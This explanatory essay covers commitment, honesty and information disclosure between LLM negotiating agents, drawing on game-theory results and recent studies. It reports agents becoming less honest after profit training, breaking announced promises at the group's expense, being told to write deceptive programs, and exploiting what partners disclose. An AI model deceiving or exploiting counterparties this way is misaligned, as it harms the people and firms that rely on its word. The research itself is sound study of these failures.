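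Buyers overstate their demand to secure spare capacity and understate it to get a better price, so a wholesaler negotiating over both capacity and price can't correct a retailer's reported demand by subtracting a fixed percentage.

Training agents to make more money can make them less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, by rewarding it for its own profit but not for deception. Its honesty rating fell by 0.35 points when it trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when it trained as a seller. One group of trained sellers pushed the average price above the buyers' limits, so the buyers lost money. When a single model trained in both roles and then bargained with itself, it closed fewer deals, and in some conditions the combined gain fell by up to 14 percentage points.

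### Promises that agents don't keep

Sensitivities are forecasts, but other agents may treat them as promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games where players announce a plan and then choose in private. In one, a fishing game, each player catches up to five fish, and everyone gets nothing if the catch averages more than three per player. Across all six games, the models departed from their announced plans in 56.6% of scenarios.

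That figure may understate how trustworthy the models are, because the researchers wrote the announcements and some were bad plans. If three players have announced 3 fish each and the model has supposedly announced 5, the total of 14 exceeds the limit of 12. If the model catches only 3, it breaks its word but keeps the group within the limit. Models took 72.9% of the chances to benefit themselves without harming the group. But they also took 38.4% of the chances to benefit themselves at the group's expense, which would worry a trading partner.

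Agents seem to break fewer promises when they make the promises themselves. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents played a game about contributing to a common fund. Qwen had by far the worst record, breaking 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises. Grok usually contributed little but almost never misled the others about it. The games and models differ too much from those of Shi and colleagues for a direct comparison.

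### Making "I will if you will" binding

One Fishbanks agent offered to keep its fleet small if the others did the same. Without enforcement, the others can't rely on that offer, because once they have cut back, the agent's company earns more by sending out extra boats. A binding conditional commitment requires the company to hold back if the others do, so they can rely on it when they decide.

Computer programs can make such commitments if they can read each other before acting. Tennenholtz (2004) proved in *Program Equilibrium* that this makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The two retailers could each submit a program that reports "I can wait" if the other program is identical to it, and "I can't" otherwise. If both submit this program, they pay $20 each. If A submits anything else, B's program reports "I can't" and A pays at least $30. Neither retailer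 gains by changing its program alone.

Tennenholtz also proved that, with any number of players, programs can sustain any outcome in which each player does at least as well as it could if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. For the retailers, that means any outcome in which neither pays more than $30 on average. This includes the original bad outcome, in which both deny that they can wait, so agents with readable programs can cooperate but still have to choose to.

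Carelessly written conditional commitments can contradict one another. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. The solution is to make each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire either a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers. Each spouse can safely hire a flexible lawyer, because that lawyer will be aggressive if the other side's is tough.

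For two players, Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger result than Tennenholtz's. The commitments in their model can also sustain outcomes that need a shared random choice, such as a coin toss to decide who gives way, and either player remains free not to commit. The researchers warn that the commitment devices in the proof are mathematical constructions that may not exist naturally.

An agent that commits to its actions can still misreport its private information. The two retailers already knew that both could wait. If they hadn't, A could have submitted the agreed program and fed it a false cost. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) finds that, in such cases, binding commitments can achieve only outcomes that give nobody a reason to misreport. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni, 2022) adds commitments of the form "I will reveal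 my costs if you reveal yours". These can lead to efficient outcomes in some cases where revealing information unconditionally does not. The retailers would need proof of their costs, such as audited accounts, because a bare statement could still be false.

### Commitments between language-model agents

Tennenholtz's rule requires identical programs, so one extra space would end the cooperation. A language model could instead judge what the other program does, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this skill on 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with the programs' descriptive titles hidden and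 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Current models are probably better at this, but a program written to mislead its reader would be harder to judge.

The researchers then had agents write programs for two games and revise them after seeing their opponents' earlier code. Agents told to use deception didn't score much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types of agent became more common, cooperative and deceptive populations could both survive in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents that maximised their own score took over, so readable code didn't guarantee cooperation.

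Firms might prefer a contract that an outside system enforces. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested agents that had to trade while moving towards their goals. An agent often had to help first and benefit later, which tempted its partner to default. Some contracts were compiled into code, while others stayed in ordinary language and had to be interpreted. Contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

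Contract terms generally have to bind both sides. *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for ways to sustain cooperation, cites an earlier proof that payments each player promises independently don't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In its tests, each agent drafts a contract, and the agents then vote on which to use.

### What an honest agent gives away

Tennenholtz's method would require firms to reveal the code and instructions that A2A lets them keep private. Reporting a sensitivity reveals much less but can still cost a firm money. Suppose a retailer orders 120 units at $10 each and truthfully says that it would order only 2 fewer if the price rose by 10%. If each unit costs the wholesaler $6, the wholesaler can raise its profit from $480 to $590 by charging $11, and the retailer pays $1 more for each of the 118 units it still buys.

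Untrained agents have been bad at exploiting such information. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents told about a partner's preferences understood them well but didn't reliably get better deals. In tests by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents that knew both price limits did worse than partners that knew only their own. The buyer got 58% to 70% of the combined gain when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller got 62% to 68% when only the buyer did. The side with less information tended to start with a demanding offer, and the other side conceded.

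A firm shouldn't rely on this weakness. Buyers that knew the seller's limit increased their share of the gain by 34 to 37 percentage points after training for profit. Training agents to bargain harder may also train them to exploit what others disclose.

Secrecy can also lead agents to try to accept deals that would lose them money. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 agents did this in 13 of 180 negotiations with limited information and in none of 90 with full information. These were mistakes, since the agents always knew their own costs or values. A safeguard blocked all 13 attempts.

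A retailer can tell the wholesaler how its orders respond to customer demand, which helps the wholesaler plan, without revealing how they respond to price. It can also give a range instead of an exact figure. Revealing the response to demand still carries some risk if goods run short, because a wholesaler that knows which customer can best cope with a smaller delivery may cut that customer's order first.
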